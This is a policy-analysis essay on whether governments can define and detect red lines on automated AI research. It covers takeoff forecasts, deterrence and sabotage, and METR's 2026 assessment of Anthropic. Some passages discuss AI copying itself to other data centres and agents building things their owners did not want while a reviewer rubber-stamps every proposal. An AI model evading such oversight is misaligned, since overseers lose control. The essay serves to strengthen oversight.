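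Training time also slows takeoff, since a new frontier model takes weeks or months to train. Eth and Davidson thought this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because developers could use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Still, an 18-day takeoff leaves little time for even one ordinary training run. It would require very short runs, or improvements that developers can add to an already trained model.

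### Days, months or years

In MIRI's April 2025 critique of MAIM, David Abecassis warned that a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Even if it took months, he argued, a state that waited for a developer to deploy such systems would be reacting at the last possible moment. He saw very little "breakout" distance (a term from nuclear policy) between a use that everyone accepts, such as AI that writes software on its own, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

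Hendrycks and Khoja took Abecassis to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks. They replied that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt."

Davidson and Houlden's estimates support Hendrycks and Khoja on the pace, since getting through five years of progress in days or weeks would take a g of around 100. But breakout distance concerns Y, which could be small even if g is modest. If the danger is only one year of ordinary progress past the line, a g of 10 leaves about five weeks.

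The projections that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on also run until superintelligence arrives, but intervention might stop working long before then. A developer's AI might first become good enough at computer security to keep saboteurs out, or copy itself to other data centres. "Months to years" is also a wide range. The government in the example would only just finish in time if superintelligence arrived in four months, but would have years to spare if it arrived in four years.

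Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM calls for would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis had already considered moving the line back to the development of models capable of running a recursion, but thought it would be hard to police. A developer that only wants a better programming model may also get a better AI researcher. Developers can't predict exactly how good their next model will be, and they can make it more capable after training, for example by giving it better tools.

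A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. The plan was for states to win inspections by threatening to strike if a line were crossed, but Abecassis found this circular because they could not monitor the line without inspections. The problem doesn't arise at home, where a government can send inspectors. For foreign projects, Abecassis preferred to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chips and large data centres.

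### How soon the line might arrive

The forecasts changed considerably in November 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguished two possible implications of the new evidence. AI may fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and progress may be more likely to accelerate afterwards. Earlier automation would leave governments less time to prepare, and faster progress after that point would shorten the warning time.

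METR's time horizon is one measure of how quickly AI is approaching the line. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 110 days. The doubling time had been around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, according to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR has since added harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but horizons now seem to be doubling nearly twice as fast as they did historically.

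Public models can now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over six more doublings, or about 22 months at the current rate. That would be in the autumn of 2028, or sooner if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

A long time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean that a model can run a research programme. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where results may take months. If judgement remains the last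 human contribution, forecasts based on the time horizon will predict full automation too early.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to include judgement. It forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. A company could have this ability without starting a recursion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that point to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

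They calculated that METR's findings about Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and then tried several methods of extrapolating:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
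| Continue the growth in how much AI's help increases with each benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match today's 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

The closeness of the dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods depend heavily on data from one company. The full model gives a later date if it also has to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of the year.

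A government might worry most about how badly the forecasters had missed what was already happening. In their previous update, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz replied that the companies had been saying this for some time and nobody should have been surprised. Still, people who follow AI for a living misjudged its current pace, and in the worked example officials must recognise a point four months before a recursion.

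### What might follow the crossing

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the most detailed public argument for a fast takeoff from the new evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic and has not seen the parts Anthropic redacted. The argument starts from METR's estimate that overall progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and infers how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

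Overall progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to do all the accelerating. For example, if software used to supply half of all progress, it now has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Cotra used a range of two to three times. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumed a Cobb-Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics, in which the two matter about equally. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so with the same compute, multiplying progress by two to three takes four to nine times the labour.

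Ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimated an uplift of about ten, meaning each researcher does about ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra called this extrapolation naive, and it is sensitive to the starting figure. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3. With software supplying half of progress, and before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, that range implies a labour uplift of about 2.6 to 25. The staff reports fit Cotra's figure well, but people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

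The same assumptions give a rough idea of g in a full recursion. Suppose AI copies increased a laboratory's research labour a thousandfold, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues. Software progress would be about 32 times faster (the square root of 1,000), and overall progress about 16 times faster. The five years in the worked example would shrink to a little under four months. Reaching a g of 100 would require about 40,000 times as much labour.

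This estimate may be too high, because a thousand copies working in parallel achieve less than one researcher thinking a thousand times faster. It may also be too low after the first few months if r is above 1. But it suggests that a takeoff lasting days would need something more than many AI researchers, such as strong compounding or a very small Y.

Davidson was more cautious than Cotra or Lifland and colleagues. The feedback loop behind an explosion has three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Because of the new evidence, Davidson thinks AI supplies much more labour than expected, and raised the estimate for the last stage a little. The evidence is less informative about whether compute holds back the second stage. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though the growth of training compute did not, which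 counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. It does not rule out a view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace.

Some algorithms may also help only in larger models, so developers with a fixed amount of training compute might never find them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concluded that an explosion "could still go either way".

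Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Progress from today's models, past the line and on to AI that capable, would then take less than 14 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that also covers many sceptics, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. If he is right, a government that needs four months to prepare has to be doing so already. If compute limits the pace, as Davidson thinks it might, the government could still have most of a year after AI crosses the line.

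### Making the takeoff slower

Governments could also try to reduce g instead of moving the line. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, here meaning the use of each new model to improve its successors. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

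Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to the 18 days of the fastest case in the worked example. The total of about 102 days is still too short for a government that needs four months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

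The real delay would be shorter, since a company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited. It could also train fewer generations with a bigger jump between them, and so wait less often. A longer wait would still help protect a government whose forecast was wrong, because it would slow the takeoff after the line was crossed, even if nobody had noticed yet.

A waiting period in one country does not restrain AI projects in others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Sabotage might slow a foreign project, but in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, covert attacks by the United States and China on each other's AI projects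 only slowed development and never stopped it. Such a delay would lengthen the warning time, but a further response would still be needed.

### Whether a middle speed avoids the dilemma

A bright line would work best if takeoff is neither very fast nor very slow. In a fast takeoff, research changes abruptly when AI takes it over, so officials can easily see that the line has been crossed but have no time to act. If takeoff is slow, they have plenty of time, but research speeds up so gradually that they may struggle to say when the line was crossed.

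In the worked example, a bright line could work for any g between roughly 4 and 15. Suppose outsiders notice the crossing only if the pace at least doubles. If progress already runs at twice the ordinary pace, g has to be at least 4. For a four-month response to succeed with the danger five years away, g can't be above 15.

That is a fairly wide range, but it depends on Y. If the danger is only two years away, the upper limit falls to 6. In either case, the upper limit would double if the government could respond in two months instead of four, so preparation may improve a bright line more than a better definition would.

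Davidson and Houlden's central guess, an eightfold jump in software progress, falls just inside the range. It would make overall progress about 4.5 times faster if software supplies half of that progress. On the same assumption, their full range of 2 to 32 times faster software progress becomes about 1.5 to 16.5 times faster overall progress. The low end is already below the pace METR estimates at Anthropic, where people still take part in the research. Some of the acceleration they attributed to full automation therefore seems to be arriving before full automation does.

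This exposes a weakness in the dilemma, which treats a takeoff as either fast or slow throughout. How easy the line is to see depends on the pace in the months around the crossing, while the warning time depends on the pace afterwards. Research could speed up gradually while people are still involved and keep accelerating after they leave, which would blur the line and shorten the warning. Cotra's extrapolation looks close to this case.

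If people still do a tenth of the original work at the original speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. Automating that last tenth could then cause a sudden jump, after which a shortage of chips might hold the pace steady for months. In that case, a government would have a visible line and enough time to act on it.

A government has to choose its line before it knows how fast the takeoff will be, because it can only measure g after the crossing. It could plan for the worst and place the line one full response time (four months in the example) before the expected recursion. If the takeoff were slow, the government would then have acted earlier than necessary, which would do little harm if it had ordered a domestic inspection but a great deal if it had attacked another country. People would also still be doing part of the research at the earlier line, so the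 complete absence of human involvement could no longer mark it.

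## The case that gradual automation leaves no clear point

A government that draws its line before full automation has to pick a stage at which people still do part of the research. Critics of bright lines doubt that any such stage is clearly identifiable, and some doubt that full automation is either. AI already does part of the research, its share rises in small steps, and no single step seems to justify inspections, let alone sabotage. A government that waits for a step that justifies a response on its own may therefore never respond.

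Recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this description. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar rise. Before June, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Neither company reported a day when AI moved from assisting human researchers to doing the research with their help.

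Automation can be too gradual to have a clear turning point and still move too fast for officials to keep up. The change from one day to the next is small, but at Anthropic's pace the share rises by about 20 percentage points in four months, which is how long the government in the worked example needs to respond.

### Salami slicing

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, draws a version of this argument from the study of deterrence. In salami slicing, a state takes something forbidden in steps, each too small to justify the threatened response. Abecassis notes that deterrence already faces this problem over Ukraine and Taiwan. With AI research, nobody has to plan the steps. Each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last, and companies adopt it because it is useful.

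Suppose that a strike would do 10 units of harm to the state that launches it, and that its rival takes 100 small steps, each of which adds 1 unit of danger. The harm from a strike is ten times the danger from any one step. But if the state lets all 100 steps pass, it faces 100 units of danger, which is ten times the harm from a strike and would have justified one.

The state should weigh its response against everything the response would prevent, including the rival's future steps, rather than against the latest step alone. This gives the state a reason to act at some point, but not at any particular step, so the rival can always hope that the state won't respond to the current one.

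The usual remedy is to fix a line in advance, so that the state makes one decision about all the slices. This works best if the line is conspicuous. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found deterrence theory, observed that armies could keep to a limit of no poison gas more easily than to a limit of some gas, because any amount other than none is open to haggling. Full autonomy is a similarly conspicuous line, since "no people" is a simpler limit than "few people". Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they describe a recursion as distinct from today's AI-assisted research.

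### The sorites paradox

Philosophers have argued about small steps since ancient Greece. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, goes like this:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap.
3. Therefore a million grains of sand are not a heap.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion that a million grains are no more a heap than one grain. It is false, so something must be wrong with the reasoning, but philosophers still disagree about what. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know. Others think a pile can be a heap to some degree.

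The argument against a line for AI research can make the same mistake of concluding from a vague boundary that the two ends are alike. It assumes that research that is 1% automated does not warrant intervention and that one more percentage point never makes the difference, and concludes that fully automated research does not warrant intervention either. The same reasoning also works in reverse. If fully automated research warrants intervention, and removing one percentage point never makes the difference, then governments should intervene against research that uses no AI at all.

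Because automation is gradual, people may not all recognise the point at which recursive self-improvement becomes dangerous, but it could still be dangerous.

Legislatures often deal with vague boundaries by choosing a number. People mature gradually, but a country needs a voting age, and 18 is within the range of reasonable answers. A government could likewise set a threshold at 90% automation. The exact figure would be arbitrary, but it would still give a yes-or-no answer.

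A percentage threshold may be good enough for domestic regulation. If companies need a licence at 90% automation, a company at 89% doesn't need one and a company at 91% does, and neither result is terrible. A state that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre at 90% has a harder task, because it has to convince its own public, its allies and the rival that 91% is worth a war when 89% was not.

People may also argue about the line when they should be responding. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has already happened with other red lines. In its account, companies deploy a new capability and the argument about definitions begins afterwards.

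### What AI researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked people who build and study AI for their views on these subjects. They invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through earlier participants' recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research that also funded the study. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

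Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected it to come in stages, from assistance to full automation. Self-improvement seemed "much more gradual" to one researcher at a leading company, who objected to the "all or nothing view" that somebody would one day try it and get it working.

Participants nevertheless split over red lines, which the interviewers had defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw difficulties. Field and colleagues grouped the difficulties into three problems:

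- **Specification.** The more precisely someone defines the line, the less it matches the danger.
- **Verification and enforcement.** A researcher at a leading company expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Self-improvement is also hard to delimit, since even a compiler, the ordinary program that turns code into machine instructions, can optimise software. Some participants thought that enforcement would take unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control.
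- **Timing and competition.** A line that comes too early holds back useful work, and one that comes too late is useless. One participant thought that automation might arrive and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm for nothing.

A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This resembles Kaplow's view that rules are crude but easy to follow. Several of the sceptics preferred more transparency to a fixed line.

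We can't infer from the study what AI researchers in general believe, because only 14% of those invited took part, and people who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to do so. The first author alone devised the themes from the transcripts, and no one else checked them. Claude grouped the participants by their positions on questions such as red lines.

The interviewers also defined automated AI research broadly, as any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Today's coding agents already do that, so the 20 participants who named it as a severe risk were not necessarily thinking of full automation. The interviews took place when the best models could handle software tasks of an hour or two, compared with up to 27 hours now, and someone who thought a red line premature then might not think so today. But the three problems don't depend on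 how many participants raised them. Specification is the hardest of the three to solve with more effort or money.

### The specification problem

A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". If a line describes the danger itself, such as "AI research that could escape human control", neither a company nor an inspector could say whether a given project had crossed it. Officials therefore look for something they can count, but anything they can count leaves out part of what makes the research dangerous.

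| Possible line | A harmless project that crosses it | A dangerous project that does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 95% of the code | AI writes routine code while people choose every experiment | People still write a tenth of the code, but AI chooses the experiments |
| Agents work ten hours for each human hour | Thousands of agents watch for errors and tidy up old software | A few very capable agents do the important research |
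| AI does 90% of the tasks in a fixed list | People still do the tasks that set the pace | AI does new kinds of work that aren't on the list |

The companies' own figures show how large the gap can be. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In March, its researchers estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Counting those four years would make AI's share of the work look enormous, but nobody would have done that work without AI.

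Even a perfect measure of how much faster people work with AI would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI sped up its staff roughly 40-fold, about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough. If a government set its threshold at fivefold, it would coincide with a doubling of progress under Redwood's estimate but fall far short of one under Anthropic's.

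The share of tasks that AI does seems closer to what matters, but somebody has to decide how much each task counts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 categories and weighted them by the staff time spent on each. People spend less time on a task once AI takes it over, so the task counts for less if the company updates the weights, and if it keeps the old ones, it is measuring a way of working that no longer exists. Because the 26% figure includes work that people still supervise at a high level, it could also reach 100% without anyone starting a recursion.

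The measure may become a worse indicator of the danger once a penalty depends on it. A company could get back under the threshold without slowing its research by giving people some easy coding to do or splitting tasks differently. Researchers do not have a better measure ready. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for understanding or forecasting automated AI research. Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, but they say in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work.

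Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Laws also constrain people using imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and let states clarify it through continuing talks.

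A deliberately ambiguous line handles the specification problem well because it stays close to the danger, but it handles salami slicing less well. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is a single event, however vague the threshold, while research can pass from assisted to autonomous without one. A court can also decide what was "reasonable" and make both parties accept its ruling, but no court can do that for the United States and China. An ambiguous line may still deter, but states lose the main attraction of a bright line, which is a yes-or-no answer to whether it has been crossed.

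### Whether the last step is a break

If full automation changed the research abruptly, officials would have a natural place for the line and much less need for an arbitrary number. How abrupt the change is depends on how much the last remaining people slow the research down. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives a first answer. Let h be the share of the original work that still goes at human pace, and let s be how many times faster AI does the rest. Then

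speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

If AI does 90% of a project that used to take people a year, and works 100 times as fast as they did, its part takes just over three days, while the human part still takes 36.5. The project then takes about 40 days, roughly nine times as fast as before, and people account for nearly all of that time.

| Share of work automated | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI is unlimited in speed |
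|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI works at 100 times human speed, automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace. Automating the last 1% also doubles it, from 50 to 100 times the original. The pace rises very steeply near the end, but without a jump. A laboratory halfway through that last 1% would be working at about 67 times its original pace.

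If AI had unlimited speed, the last step of automation would be a real break, because people would no longer limit the pace. But no actual AI has unlimited speed.

The formula also shows how much difference the last step makes. Automating everything that remains multiplies the pace by

1 + h(s − 1).

If people do the last 1% of the work and AI is ten times faster than they are, handing that work to AI speeds up the research by only 9%, which outsiders would probably never notice. If people do the last 10% and AI is 100 times faster, the research becomes almost 11 times faster. A large jump happens only if AI is much faster than people and takes over a substantial share of the work all at once.

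Critics of the line can point out that a laboratory may be dangerous well before its work is 100% automated. In the worked example, the danger was five years of ordinary progress away. At 50 times the ordinary pace, a laboratory with 99% of its work automated would cover that distance in about five weeks. If a government waited for full automation before intervening, the danger might arrive first. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR similarly criticized a risk report by Anthropic, saying that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

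Defenders of a bright line can reply that half automation and full automation are still extremely different, which the sorites paradox allows. If AI works at 100 times human speed, automating 90% of the work makes the whole process about nine times faster, and automating the last 10% makes it 100 times faster. That gives a government a reason to put its line near 90% rather than 50%. The choice would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the line would come just before the steepest increase in speed.

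### Compute limits and uneven tasks

The formula assumes that people are the only bottleneck, but laboratories also have to wait for experiments and training runs. Suppose a tenth of the original research time is spent on waiting that AI cannot shorten. If AI is 100 times faster than people and people still do 1% of the work, research goes 8.4 times faster. When AI takes over that last 1%, the figure rises only to 9.2. Compute limits therefore make a recursion less dangerous but also make its start harder to see.

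Developers may find ways around some of the waiting, but OpenAI expects compute may hold progress back more as other bottlenecks shrink. If it does, the pace of research may not visibly change when the last people leave.

Another assumption is that a laboratory cannot make up for a shortage of human work with more AI work. In practice it sometimes can. If people with good judgement are scarce, AI could run 50 experiments instead of waiting for somebody to pick the best one. Tadepalli includes this in a model of AI research, using a number σ (sigma) that is 0 if tasks cannot replace one another and approaches 1 as they become easier to replace. However much AI labour it has, a laboratory can then do at most

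(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as much research as its people could do alone. If σ is 0, this is the familiar 1/h, so people who do a tenth of the tasks limit the laboratory to ten times its former output. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. The supply of AI labour would probably run short long before people became the bottleneck, and removing the last of them would change little.

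Tadepalli's model has no moment of full automation, because people always keep some of the tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. If they start with half the work, their share falls to 20%, then 8%, then about 3%. Progress can still accelerate without more chips or people, but only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run it also falls quickly enough, so that the same chips supply more and more AI labour.

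Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are weak and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The model is also unsuited to studying full automation, so it cannot show that the last step would be harmless. But if the model is even roughly right, an intelligence explosion could begin without any laboratory crossing a threshold set at full autonomy.

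The best reason to expect a sudden change is that some research tasks are harder to automate than others. Fifteen of the 25 researchers in the interview study distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write. People might therefore keep doing this kind of work for some time after AI has taken over everything else. If a new model could then do it too, the human share of the work could drop from perhaps a tenth to almost nothing within weeks. One participant at a leading company expected something like this once models can reliably judge their own answers, because human time would then no longer limit them.

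Some evidence suggests that AI models' research judgement improves gradually. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared these proposals with the researcher's choices. It rated the proposal from the best model of November 2025 higher 51% of the time, and the proposal from the best model of April 2026 higher 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

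Five months of results on one narrow test, with Claude as the judge, show that AI can have research judgement to a degree, but they are too limited to settle whether AI will acquire the last human skill slowly or suddenly. A commenter on *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that uneven abilities and many small improvements make clear red lines harder to draw. That seems right for now, although uneven abilities could still produce a clear break at the end.

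### The human who approves everything

Even if AI acquires its abilities gradually, a company has to decide when to take people out of the process, and a government might hope to use the date of that decision as its threshold for intervention. One professor in the interview study expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

The rubber-stamp problem is that a company can avoid crossing a line set at "no human involvement" by keeping people involved only formally. AI agents propose each new experiment or model, and an employee approves every proposal without really examining it. If AI is 100 times faster and the approvals amount to 0.1% of the original work, the company works 91 times faster than before, only 9% slower than it would without the approvals.

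An employee who approves everything also provides almost none of the safety that human oversight is supposed to bring. If the agents began to build something their owners did not want, the employee would approve that too. The laboratory would move nearly as fast as one where AI improves itself without human approval, and the risk of losing control would be nearly as high.

The Beijing wording, which requires human assistance as well as approval, only partly closes this gap, because the employee could fix a typing error in each proposal and claim to have assisted. At the other extreme, under a very strict reading of "no human involvement", nobody could ever cross the line, since someone at some point told the agents to start.

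A better definition would depend on whether the person makes a difference. If a computer program that approved everything could take over the job and the research would go on just as before, the person was not meaningfully involved. A low rejection rate does not prove this, because the proposals may simply be good. Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude less and less over the past year, which could reflect better work, less careful checking or both. A regulator could learn more by slipping flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer caught, much as airports test their security staff with fake weapons.

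Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's software before it can be accepted. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But as people come to rely on the reviewer, they may end up approving one AI's opinion of another AI's work. Competition pushes companies in that direction, because as AI gets faster, each hour of careful human review means giving up more progress.

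Testing whether reviewers make a difference also turns a yes-or-no line back into a matter of degree. A reviewer who catches 40% of the planted flaws is more involved than one who catches 10%, and someone has to decide what rate is high enough. A domestic regulator could set a minimum and send inspectors to run the test, but a foreign government could not. A rival accused of starting a recursion could truthfully reply that a person had approved every step.

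## Whether a crossing can be detected

Anthropic has had to judge whether it crossed the threshold for automated research in its own voluntary safety policy. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, METR and outside observers gave different answers, even though the company was cooperating and had shown METR confidential data. No government has yet had to make this judgment about a developer, and one watching a foreign laboratory would have much less information.

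### Twice the fastest earlier pace

In 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The more recent wording is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

Under that version, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

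1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw before AI helped much. Anthropic measures that fastest rate only over periods of at least three model generations, so a short burst doesn't count.

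"Double" means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain, and two such years make a gain of

9 × 9 = 81.

A company at double the baseline rate would make that 81-fold gain in a single year.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. An earlier version of the policy had what Semafor called a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026. It now plans measures such as keeping logs of all critical AI development, searching them for signs of trouble, and publishing risk reports for outside experts to review.

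Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. A government would want to take that decision away from the company, but its officials would still have to make the same measurements.

### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Some of the relevant models were not public, including one that, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public model.

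METR also read a private version of the report, which was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

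In early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its filing, as Cotra quotes it, warned investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing and a review of the August report. The review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The next day Cotra wrote that, judging by METR's findings and Anthropic's own policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

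These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Anthropic's August statement and METR's review were about July's models, while Cotra relied on data up to October. The statements also rest on different standards of proof. Someone can think the factor is probably a little below two and still find it plausible that it is above two. Anthropic's policy sets a number but does not specify how sure anyone has to be that the company has reached it.

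The standard of proof would matter even more in a law. If officials could act whenever a crossing was plausible, they could have acted on the July models. If they had to show that a crossing was more likely than not, METR's published estimates would still leave them in doubt.

### What METR measured

METR had better access than any outsider had previously described. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

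The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A plain average would not work, because older models never took the newest tests and strong models get nearly everything right on the oldest. The index instead gives every model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results. In simplified form,

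expected share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)).

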